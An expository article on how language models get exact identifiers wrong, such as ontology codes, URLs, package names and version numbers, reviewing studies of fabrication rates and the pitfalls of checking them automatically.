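# Calibration of language models on exact strings such as URLs, hashes and version numbers

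## Exact identifiers, and what it means to know one

A large language model learns from a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues. Many people now use these models as reference works, and a model can usually explain what a software library does, what a paper argued or what a disease looks like. Models are less reliable when the answer has to be one exact string of characters, such as the paper's DOI (the permanent code a publisher registers for an article), the library's current version number or the disease's code in a medical database. A model can produce a wrong string as fluently as a right one. Telling them apart from the model's output depends on its calibration, which is roughly how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

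A language model can find the right medical term and still give the wrong code for it. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary of about 19,000 signs and symptoms, used mainly to describe rare diseases. Each entry pairs a name with a seven-digit code. Ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251, for example. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models could give the matching HPO term and code for 1,820 phrases from descriptions of inherited neurological diseases. In most of their errors, the models found the right term, or nearly the right one, but attached the code of some other concept.

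*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ChatGPT-3.5. Asked for the code for "Vascular dilatation", the model did not recognise the term and offered "Arterial dilation" with the code HP:0012824. "Arterial dilation" is a fair paraphrase, but the code belongs to the entry "Severity". Software that relied on the code would record something meaningless about the patient, even though a doctor would understand the answer.

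In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) conclude that models often fail to give the correct code even when they accurately understand the concept. Their own test asked only for codes, so they assumed this understanding more than they measured it, but the errors in the 1,820-phrase test are consistent with their conclusion.

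### Why near misses count for nothing

An *exact identifier* is a string that names one thing and is useless or misleading if any character is wrong. URLs, DOIs, hashes, package names and version numbers are examples. A *semantic claim* is a statement that can be worded in many ways and still be correct, such as a description of what a library does.

A term and its code need different marking. Hier and colleagues could mark the code by comparing two strings. A term can be correct without matching exactly, as when "decreased reflexes" is given for "diminished reflexes". To decide such cases, they needed a numerical similarity score, an assessment by GPT-3.5 and finally a human expert, and they still call their notion of equivalence qualitative.

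A code that is wrong by one digit can mean something unrelated. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Gene Ontology (GO), a vocabulary for what genes and their products do. GO:0060219 is the development of light-sensing cells in the eye, while GO:0060519 is cell adhesion during the growth of prostate buds. When GPT-4 gave a wrong GO code that matched an existing entry, the entry's name often shared words with the right one. In a gene database, such a code is still a wrong annotation, and it is harder to spot than an absurd one.

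### Four sorts of identifier

How a model could arrive at the right string depends on where the string came from in the first place.

Some identifiers partly show what they refer to. Developers tend to name packages after what they do, web addresses often contain the page's title, and the gene symbol TP53 stands for tumor protein p53. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, call such identifiers "lexicalized" and tested whether the resemblance between name and identifier helps a model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 200 extra pairs of names and identifiers from each of three vocabularies, then asked it about pairs they had held back. When the model had to supply a gene symbol, 7.0% of the held-back pairs went from wrong to right and 4.6% went from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.4 percentage points. With Gene Ontology (GO) codes,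 the model learned 77% of the pairs it trained on and less than 1% of the others.

A model can sometimes work out a meaningful name it never memorised, though not dependably. Because such names are meaningful, its mistakes can also be convincing. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) suspect that research agents invent web addresses by blending patterns from pages they have retrieved. They could not inspect the commercial systems to check.

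Ontology codes and many DOI suffixes (the part after the slash) are arbitrarily assigned numbers. Kidney development is GO:0001822 and kidney morphogenesis is GO:0060993, and neither code can be worked out from the term's name. Bombieri and colleagues chose their vocabularies for this reason, so that a right answer has to come from memory. A random guess among the 42,854 GO concepts in their test would be right about once in 43,000 tries, so luck adds almost nothing to the score. A model that hasn't memorized a code can do no better than produce a string in the right format.

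Version numbers follow a sequence, so anyone who has seen 2.4.1 can guess that 2.4.2 or 2.5.0 will follow, and will often be right. But people usually want the latest version, or the one that fixes a particular bug, and that answer can change after the model's training ends. A model may have learned the correct version and still be wrong by the time someone asks, and nothing in its training text would lower its confidence.

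A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing a single byte of the file gives an entirely different string, so a model has no pattern to guess from. SHA-256, a common kind of hash, has 64 characters and 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Unless a model runs the calculation, it can get a hash right only if that string appeared in its training text often enough for it to memorize, as might be true of the hash of an empty file. If the file is new or private, the model should have close to zero confidence in a hash it recalls.

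### Four questions about a string

A model's answer can be wrong in several ways, and a study that counts only one of them can be far too reassuring. Four questions are worth asking separately.

Models are good at reproducing simple formats. AI4Curation, a guide for people who maintain scientific databases, notes that they can reproduce the GO pattern of a prefix and seven digits, but will fill it with codes that don't exist. They do worse with stricter formats. SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, ends every code with a check digit calculated from the digits before it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that 18% to 54% of the codes were invalid when models worked without retrieval, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the top of that range. In most setups, more than 99% of the invalid codes had the wrong check digit. The weakness is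 therefore not confined to the older models tested in most of these studies. Testing a check digit doesn't require a database, but about a tenth of random strings will pass.

Checking whether an identifier exists requires a *registry*, the authoritative list for that kind of identifier. A *fabricated identifier* is a well-formed string that names nothing that ever existed. Bombieri and colleagues found that fabricated codes made up 7.6% of GPT-4's wrong answers on GO and 30% on ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. On GO, more than nine wrong answers in ten would therefore have passed an existence check. *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* found so few non-existent HPO codes in the models' output that it set hallucination aside as a problem for the task, though it granted that false positives could also be counted as hallucinations.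 That qualification matters because real codes in the wrong place are the larger part of the problem here.

A *misassigned identifier*, like the code for "Severity" above, exists but names something other than what the user asked for. Catching it requires comparing the registry's entry for the code with what the user wanted. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails*, documentation for a tool that validates ontology terms, therefore has the model supply the code and its official label together, so that a program can check that they match.

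An identifier can be real but out of date or unsafe to use. Registries retire entries, and Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *When Less Is Not More*, counted 3,891 obsolete terms among the 22,879 in the HPO. Web pages also disappear. Rao and colleagues call a dead URL "stale" if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, holds a copy, and "hallucinated" if it doesn't. This rule is practical, but it counts a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it as hallucinated. A software version can exist and be exactly the one requested, yet have a known security flaw. An attacker can also register a package under a name that people are likely to install by mistake.

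### Tokens, and what a model can be said to know

A model writes in *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then either takes the most probable token (deterministic decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (stochastic decoding, or sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. The tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama 3 split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 0001251 becomes 000, 125 and 1. The whole string is right only if every token is right, and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. This product measures how likely the string is as a continuation of the text, which is different from how likely it is to be true.

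How a tokenizer splits an identifier may affect how well a model recalls it. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi found that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did better on Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) codes starting with 000, and suggested that predictable chunks help. Another possible explanation is that low numbers belong to older entries, which have had more time to spread through the literature.

Whether a model "knows" a code depends partly on how it is tested. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the codes of 800 HPO terms. With deterministic decoding, it gave the right code for 22 of them. They then drew 50 samples for each term and credited the model with *latent knowledge* of a code if at least one sample was right.

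A model is unlikely to produce an arbitrary seven-digit code by luck, so even one correct answer in fifty attempts suggests some knowledge of it. In further training, the model learned the codes that met this standard in an average of 2.9 passes through the data, against 11.4 for the rest. I expect the same standard to mean much less for package names, which a model might guess.

Latent knowledge is of little use to an agent (a model that acts through tools) when it installs a package or cites a paper. The agent's first answer has to be right, or something has to flag that it may be wrong.

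### Calibration and discrimination

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 80% of the codes it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. Three measures are standard. Below, *n* is the number of answers, *pᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, from 0 to 1, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if wrong.

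Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin *Bₘ* by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A score of zero means perfect calibration, and 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

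The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. Always stating the overall accuracy *a* gives a score of *a*(1 − *a*), which is a useful baseline.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

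$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation.

Confidence estimates can also come from outside the model. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi fitted a regression to predict whether GPT-4o would get an HPO code right, using facts such as how often curators had used the term, and reached an AUROC of 0.95. The regression's accuracy was also 95%, but GPT-4o missed so many codes that predicting failure every time would have been right 91% of the time.

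Good calibration can go with no discrimination at all. Suppose that two models each supply ten codes and get two right:

| Confidence the model gives | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on all ten codes | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the two right codes, 60% on the eight wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

The model that always answers 20% is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which codes to look up. The overconfident model is badly calibrated, but a rule that accepts only codes with confidence above 75% would keep both right answers and reject all eight wrong ones. Someone with a set of checked answers could also rescale the overconfident model's confidence to match its accuracy, whereas rescaling the constant 20% would still give every code the same confidence.

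## Checking URLs and package names, and how often they are wrong

URLs and package names are among the easiest exact identifiers to check in bulk, because a program can request web pages or query a package registry many thousands of times. These checks test whether an identifier exists, but they don't catch a working link to the wrong article. They are also sometimes wrong about whether an identifier exists, and for some systems those mistakes could account for most of the reported error rate.

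### Deciding that a URL is fabricated

Rao and colleagues use a procedure with four steps:

1. Request the page. The program first sends a HEAD request, which fetches a page's status without its content, and falls back on a full request if the server rejects that. It presents itself as an ordinary browser, because many sites turn programs away.
2. Set aside blocked requests. A server that returns the code 403 ("forbidden") has usually detected a bot, so the procedure doesn't count this as a failure. Any other error code, a failed connection or a timeout makes the URL *non-resolving*.
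3. Look for an archived copy. The program queries the Wayback Machine for any saved version of a non-resolving URL, from any date.
4. Label the URL. It is live if the page loads, and otherwise stale or fabricated, depending on whether the archive has a copy.

The third step is needed because real pages often disappear, so a dead link alone is weak evidence that a URL was made up. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites an Old Dominion University study that sampled 27.3 million URLs from the Wayback Machine and found that about 65% were dead in 2023.

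Rao and colleagues applied the procedure to two sets of answers. The first, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, with answers that its creators had already collected from 23 systems. Some of these systems are deep research agents, which search and read over many steps before writing a long report, and others are search-augmented models, which search once and answer. Rao and colleagues count 53,090 URLs for DRBench, but the ten systems they report on supplied only 23,269. The rest presumably came from the 13 systems they excluded. The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields. Three models with web search answered them and supplied 168,021 URLs.

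The ten systems tested on DRBench could all search the web, yet between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's URLs were fabricated by this definition, and between 5.4% and 18.5% didn't resolve. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of medical answers, in which models without web access gave valid URLs only 40% to 70% of the time. Search seems to greatly reduce invalid URLs but not eliminate them.

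As a group, deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their URLs, against 4.8% for search-augmented models. But the test included only two agents, and their rates differed widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent fabricated 13.3% of its URLs and supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' total, so the average mostly reflects its rate. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, a lower rate than any of the four OpenAI search-augmented models in the test (5.4% to 8.8%). One explanation Rao and colleagues offer is that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened. If so, the difference between the agents comes more from the software around the model than from what the model remembers.

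In ExpertQA, the share of URLs that did not resolve, whether stale or fabricated, varied by field from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. In healthcare and medicine, the rate was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates do not measure how often models invent URLs. For ExpertQA, the program took URLs from the parts of each provider's response that list search results and sources, so many of them may have come from the search tool rather than the model. A dead link there could just mean that the search index is out of date. Medical sites often reorganise their pages, which might explain much of the healthcare figure, but not why Claude's was so much higher than the other two.

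### Why the URL rate is not a lower bound

Gaps in the archive make real pages look fabricated, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Elsewhere, they wrongly say that gaps can make a fabricated URL look stale, and give this as one reason to treat their fabrication rates as conservative lower bounds.

In *Lost, But Preserved*, Alam (2025) calls a page "vanished" if it is dead on the live web and absent from every archive. Nobody has a good current figure for how many such pages there are. In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) found at least one archived copy for 35% to 90% of URLs, depending on where they drew their sample. That study is old, and it counted several archives besides the Wayback Machine. In *Characterizing "Permanently Dead" Links on Wikipedia*, Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha (2022) still found no copy for a "sizeable fraction"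 of dead links. They also found that many links Wikipedia had marked as permanently dead were working again, so a test on a single day can also be wrong about whether a link is permanently dead.

The Internet Archive's coverage of news is getting worse. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), 23 major news sites and Reddit block its crawler. The Guardian allows the crawler but keeps its articles out of the archive's API, which programs use to look for copies. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that hundreds of local outlets now block the archive too. When one of these sites deletes an article, a correct link to it will tend to look invented, because a program checking the link may find no archived copy.

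A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *h* be the share of a system's URLs that the procedure labels fabricated, *s* the share it labels stale, and *c* the proportion of dead but real pages that the archive holds. The true share of dead real pages is then *s*/*c*, and the share of URLs that are truly fabricated is

$$f = h - s\,\frac{1-c}{c}$$

The table applies this to five of the DRBench systems. The first two columns of figures are Rao and colleagues' results, and the last two are calculated with the formula.

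| System | Labelled fabricated | Labelled stale | Truly fabricated if *c* = 90% | Truly fabricated if *c* = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 5.2% | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 6.6% | 2.8% | about 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

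The high fabrication rates stay high under either assumption, but the low ones depend on how complete the archive is. If it holds only about two-thirds of dead pages, OpenAI's agent may have invented almost no URLs. The procedure can therefore identify a system that fabricates often, but it can't reliably distinguish one that fabricates 3% of the time from one that hardly ever does.

Other errors push the rate down. On ExpertQA, between 6.6% and 17.0% of URLs returned a 403 code, depending on the model, mostly from academic publishers. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 383 such URLs in a full browser and classed 99.7% as "not dead", but 83.8% of the sample showed only a paywall or a block page. Such a page shows that the publisher's site was running, but an invented article address on the same site could easily have given the same result. Some sites also return a success code for any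 address, real or not.

Rao and colleagues also made a judgement call about Reddit, whose links made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's URLs. Reddit blocks rapid automated checks, so they tested some of the links by hand and counted all of them as live. Excluding Reddit links raises GPT-5.1's non-resolving rate from 8.5% to 10.4%. The published rates are best treated as estimates, because they contain errors of unmeasured size in both directions.

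### Checking package names

A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer installs by name from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A registry is a much better reference for checking names than a web archive is for checking URLs, since it lists every package currently available from it. Invented package names are also riskier than invented URLs, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install the package.

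Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. A program then collected package names from the install commands and import statements in the 199,840 responses.

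The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaced the validation in earlier versions with live checks. The program looked up every doubtful name in two ways, using two of the registry's own interfaces for PyPI, and the registry and deps.dev, a separate index of packages, for npm. It repeated both queries at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four queries failed to find it, which protects against a temporary fault in one service. If the two methods disagreed, the name was classed as "unknown".

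The live check took place more than six months after the models wrote their code, and people register new packages every day. Churilov therefore counted a name as correct only if its package was created before the model's response. Of the 2,464 names checked, 2,257 did not exist, 25 had been registered since the response and still counted as fabrications, 161 already existed when the model used them, and 21 remained unknown.

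Between 3.6% and 5.0% of all package mentions were fabricated names, depending on the model. Every model had a higher rate in Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%). All five models invented the same 104 names at least once, and 54 of these are a single edit away from the name of a registered package, so a reader would probably mistake them for real ones.

Unlike Churilov's rule, the rule in *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Suppose a model's data ends in January, a developer registers a package in March, and the model writes that name in April. The name is valid under Churilov's rule because the package would install, but it counts as hallucinated under the rule in *Importing Phantoms* because the model couldn't have seen the package and must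 have guessed. Churilov's rule suits someone who wants to know whether the code worked at the time. The stricter rule is better for a study of what models know, since a lucky guess shouldn't count as knowledge.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in *We Have a Package for You!*, using prompts that Churilov later reused. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, commercial models fabricated 5.2% of the package names they gave, and open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the lowest rate in the 2026 test was almost the same, at 3.63%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the 2026 test, had a rate of 4.8%, in line with the commercial models.

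The two studies collected names differently, so comparing them doesn't establish that the best models went two years without progress. Spracklen and colleagues did not take package names from import statements. They used install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output, and otherwise asked the model which packages its code or the task would need. A model asked for a list may add guesses that it wouldn't have put in a program. The older method could plausibly have given higher rates for the same behaviour, in which case models have got worse, or missed errors in the code itself, in which case they have improved. The fall among open models is too large for the difference in method to explain, at least for the best of them. The old prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

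### How the checker gets package names wrong

Python comes with a *standard library* of modules, such as `os`, `math` and `json`, that need no installation. They aren't on PyPI as packages, so a checker that only consults PyPI will wrongly mark them as invented. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effect of this error on the scores of eight small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to list packages for a task, then scored the lists with and without the standard library among the valid names.

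With ordinary sampling, the error rate for Python was 32.3% before the correction and 24.7% after it. Across the study's eight generation methods, the uncorrected Python rate was 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points too high. For Ruby, which has fewer such modules in common use, the overestimate was at most 2.5 points. The correction can also change which method looks better. Before it, having a model criticise and revise its own list gave a higher error rate (28.4%) than always taking the most probable token (27.4%). After it, the rates were nearly equal, at 19.0% and 19.3%.

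Subtracting 9.4 points from other studies' results would be a mistake. Churilov checked the suspect names for standard-library modules and found none, so the problem depends on how a study extracts and filters names.

In Churilov's data, the biggest source of false alarms was import names. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programmers install PyYAML but import it as `yaml`. A checker that looks up the import name as a package name may report correct code as a fabrication. Earlier versions of the study made this mistake. They also relied on package lists from 2025, which lacked some packages registered before the test.

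For Claude Haiku 4.5, fixing the validation cut the number of mentions counted as fabricated from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages the old lists had missed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Whether to count those 44 is mostly a matter of choice. The remaining 12 were 11 names of unknown status and one spelling variant. Fabrication rates for all five models, which had ranged from 4.6% to 6.1%, fell by about a fifth.

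Churilov's checker must still raise some false alarms. It recognises import names using a public mapping that covers about 1,157 of the common ones, so it can flag a correct import as invented when the package is obscure and its import name differs from its package name. Because the checker is less accurate on rare packages, it is harder to tell whether models do worse on them.

A lookup can also count an invented package name as real if an attacker has already registered it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore call their rates of invented names a lower bound. As with URLs, this argument covers only errors that make the measured rate too low.

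### Errors per mention and errors per answer

The rates so far are shares of all package mentions. Churilov also reports the share of responses that contain at least one fabricated name. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest error rate per mention but the lowest per response.

Much of this comes from refusals. GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 31.51% of prompts. A refusal contains no package names, so it doesn't affect the rate per mention, but it counts as a response without an error in the rate per generation. Dividing the rate per generation by the share of prompts the model answered removes this effect, as in the last column below.

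| Model | Refusals | Fabricated, per mention | Fabricated, per generation | Per generation, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.69% |

GPT-5.4-mini moves from first place to third. The remaining differences from the per-mention ranking depend on how many packages a model names in each answer and on whether its invented packages cluster in a few answers. Djire and colleagues report an extreme case of clustering, in which a small Qwen model invented 63.1% of all the Rust packages it named. The average over prompts was 39.8%, because the model's longest lists also had the highest share of invented packages.

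The error rate per mention is more useful to someone who installs packages one at a time. The rate per generation is closer to what someone who runs whole programs will experience, as long as refusals are reported with it, since a model could reach zero by never answering.

There is little reason to think the model refused the prompts it would have got wrong, which is what would make its refusals valuable. Churilov's category includes empty responses as well as refusals, and the study ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Some of the Stack Overflow questions also don't call for code.

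Measuring calibration requires a confidence for each answer, and neither Rao and colleagues nor Churilov collected any, so their error rates can't show whether the models were calibrated. Two models that each invent 4% of their package names could differ completely in how well their confidence separates real names from invented ones. A low error rate can also make a Brier score misleading. At a 4% error rate, a model that attached 96% confidence to every name would score 0.038, which looks excellent but is only the baseline for a constant confidence.

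Low error rates also make calibration harder to study because there are few wrong answers. GPT-4.1's fabrication rate of 5.4% on DRBench comes from about 18 fabricated URLs, and an AUROC based on so few errors would be very uncertain. Spracklen and colleagues came closer to measuring confidence by asking models whether package names were valid and by repeating prompts to see whether the models invented the same names again.

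### Invented references in published papers

All of these tests prompted models and examined the output directly. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead checked what people publish, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and bioRxiv (science preprints), SSRN (social science and law preprints) and PubMed Central (journal articles in medicine and biology).

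Their program first searched for each reference's title in an index that combines two large databases of academic work, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and repaired titles the program had extracted badly. That left 1.54% without a match. The last step was a Google Scholar search.

Even then, many of the unmatched references were real. Papers from before ChatGPT also contain unmatched references, because of typing errors and obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label individual references as fabricated. They use the unmatched rate before late 2022 as a baseline and attribute the excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Projecting the trend to the end of the year gives 146,932 non-existent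 references in 2025.

The evidence linking the excess to language models is indirect but fairly strong. The excess appeared after ChatGPT's release and rose fastest from mid-2024. On arXiv, it was larger in subfields where abstracts show more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44). Most affected papers have only a few bad references, as would be expected if authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking each one.

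These percentages are far below the 19.9% to 91.4% that Zhao and colleagues cite from experiments in which models had to supply references. Most references in a published paper didn't come from a model, and authors delete some of the bad ones, so the low percentages can't serve as an error rate for any model or as evidence that models have become reliable.

The baseline is an advantage over the URL check by Rao and colleagues, which has no equivalent. If the matching program has a constant rate of false alarms, subtracting the baseline corrects for them. Running the URL check on links that people had chosen, from pages of a similar age and subject, would show how often it labels a real page fabricated.

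Zhao and colleagues' check still misses many errors. It compares only titles, so a real title with the wrong DOI passes. Invented references are also entering the databases people use for checking. By the study's estimates, 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, and 85.3% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version. Google Scholar then creates entries for some of them because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it consistently, so an invented reference will pass if enough authors copy it.

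## Checking version numbers and hashes

PyPI lists every release of a package, so a program can look up a version number much as it would a package name. Anyone with the right file or repository can check a hash automatically too. Researchers have tested the version numbers that models generate on a large scale, but have barely tested the hashes.

### The PinTrace test

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested ten models on PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven open models. The questions cover 267 libraries, chosen so that the most popular ones don't dominate.

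Each model answered every question twice. In one prompt, it was told to write a version in a comment beside every import, as in `import numpy # version==1.24.3`. In the other, it was told to write a separate requirements file, where Python projects usually list their packages and versions. The models often left the version out anyway, giving one for 26.83% to 95.18% of library uses in comments, but only 6.45% to 59.19% in requirements files.

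A program then looked up each declared version on PyPI. It marked a version invalid if PyPI had no such release, if the maintainers had withdrawn it, or if PyPI had no package of that name. A withdrawn release did once exist, so a few of the versions marked invalid may not be fabricated.

Depending on the model, 79.39% to 91.29% of the versions declared in comments existed, compared with 91.74% to 100% in requirements files. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their method, which assigned the newest release to any library without a version. But the published percentages seem to cover only declared versions. GPT-5.4 declared 176 versions in requirements files, and its score of 98.86% matches 174 out of 176. More of the difference may come from version ranges such as `numpy>=1.20`, which requirements files allow and which are easier to get right than one exact release.

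### Errors per library and errors per version

Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the ten models tested, ranks best or worst on the comment format depending on whether errors are counted per library use or per declared version. Wang and colleagues report that 7.32% of its library uses had an invalid version, the lowest rate, but 20.61% of the versions it declared did not exist, the highest rate.

Both figures can be right because Qwen3-30B declared a version for only 718 of its 2,676 library uses. Of those 718 versions, 148 were invalid. The last column below is the product of the first two, which is the share of all library uses with an invalid version.

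| Model | Uses with a declared version | Declared versions that are invalid | Invalid versions per library use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.9% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91.2% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.3% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.2% | 16.6% | 15.6% |
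| Qwen3-235B | 62.3% | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 18.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 20.6% | 5.5% |

The calculation gives 5.5% for Qwen3-30B, but the published figure is 7.32%, or 196 library uses. The 48 uses missing from the calculation probably involved libraries with no declared version whose names the program couldn't find on PyPI.

To judge a version number that a model has written, a reader needs the rate per declared version. The rate per library use makes a model look better when it leaves versions out, just as refusals made GPT-5.4-mini look better in the package test.

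Omitting a version could be useful if the model did so when its confidence was low. The versions Qwen3-30B did declare were the least accurate in the test, but it might still have omitted versions it was even more likely to get wrong. Testing this would require making the model fill in the missing versions and comparing the error rates. PinTrace collected only one answer per prompt and no measure of confidence, so its data can't show whether this happened.

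### Plausible releases that never happened

Wang and colleagues sorted 2,998 invalid version strings that models had written in comments beside imports. In 2,757 cases (91.96%), the string followed the library's numbering convention but matched no release. In the other 241, the package name wasn't on PyPI. Many of those may be the checker's mistakes, because the comment format has no place for the package's registry name.

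A model can get a version number wrong by leaving off only the last part. The Python package for OpenCV, an image-processing library, has four-part version numbers, such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76, but several models wrote 4.8.0, which is not a release of the package. MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each did this 16 times, and Qwen3.5-397B did it 14 times. A person would understand "OpenCV 4.8.0" in conversation, but an installer told to fetch exactly that version won't find it.

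Models can also guess a real version that they have never seen, and a registry check counts the guess as correct. Six models gave version 2.2.5 of NumPy, a numerical library, although it came out in April 2025, after their stated training cutoffs. They probably guessed it by continuing the sequence of earlier versions. A guess is more likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, whose cutoffs are published. The other four cutoffs are self-reported, so some of those models may have seen the release in training.

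### The pull of old releases

Models tend to choose the same few releases. Across the ten models, 75% of the versions given for the Python library Requests were 2.31.0, although it has more than 50 releases. For Django REST framework, 73% were 3.14.0, and for NumPy, the most common version, 1.24.3, made up 43%. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a version is current, because they may all have learned the same old version.

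The median version that each model chose was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff. Kimi K2.5 had the shortest lag and Qwen3.5-397B the longest, but both cutoffs are self-reported. The release dates are firmer evidence. Kimi's median version dates from July 2023 and Qwen3.5's from June 2023, although Qwen3.5's self-reported cutoff is 21 months later than Kimi's.

Wang and colleagues suggest that older releases appear more often in the training text because people have had longer to write about them and copy them into projects. That fits the results, though they didn't test it directly. The age of the questions may also contribute, since three-quarters date from 2020 to 2022, but it can't be the whole explanation because the typical version is newer than most of the questions.

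### When a real version is the wrong one

In the comment format, between 36.70% and 55.70% of tasks involved at least one library version with a security flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Most of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical.

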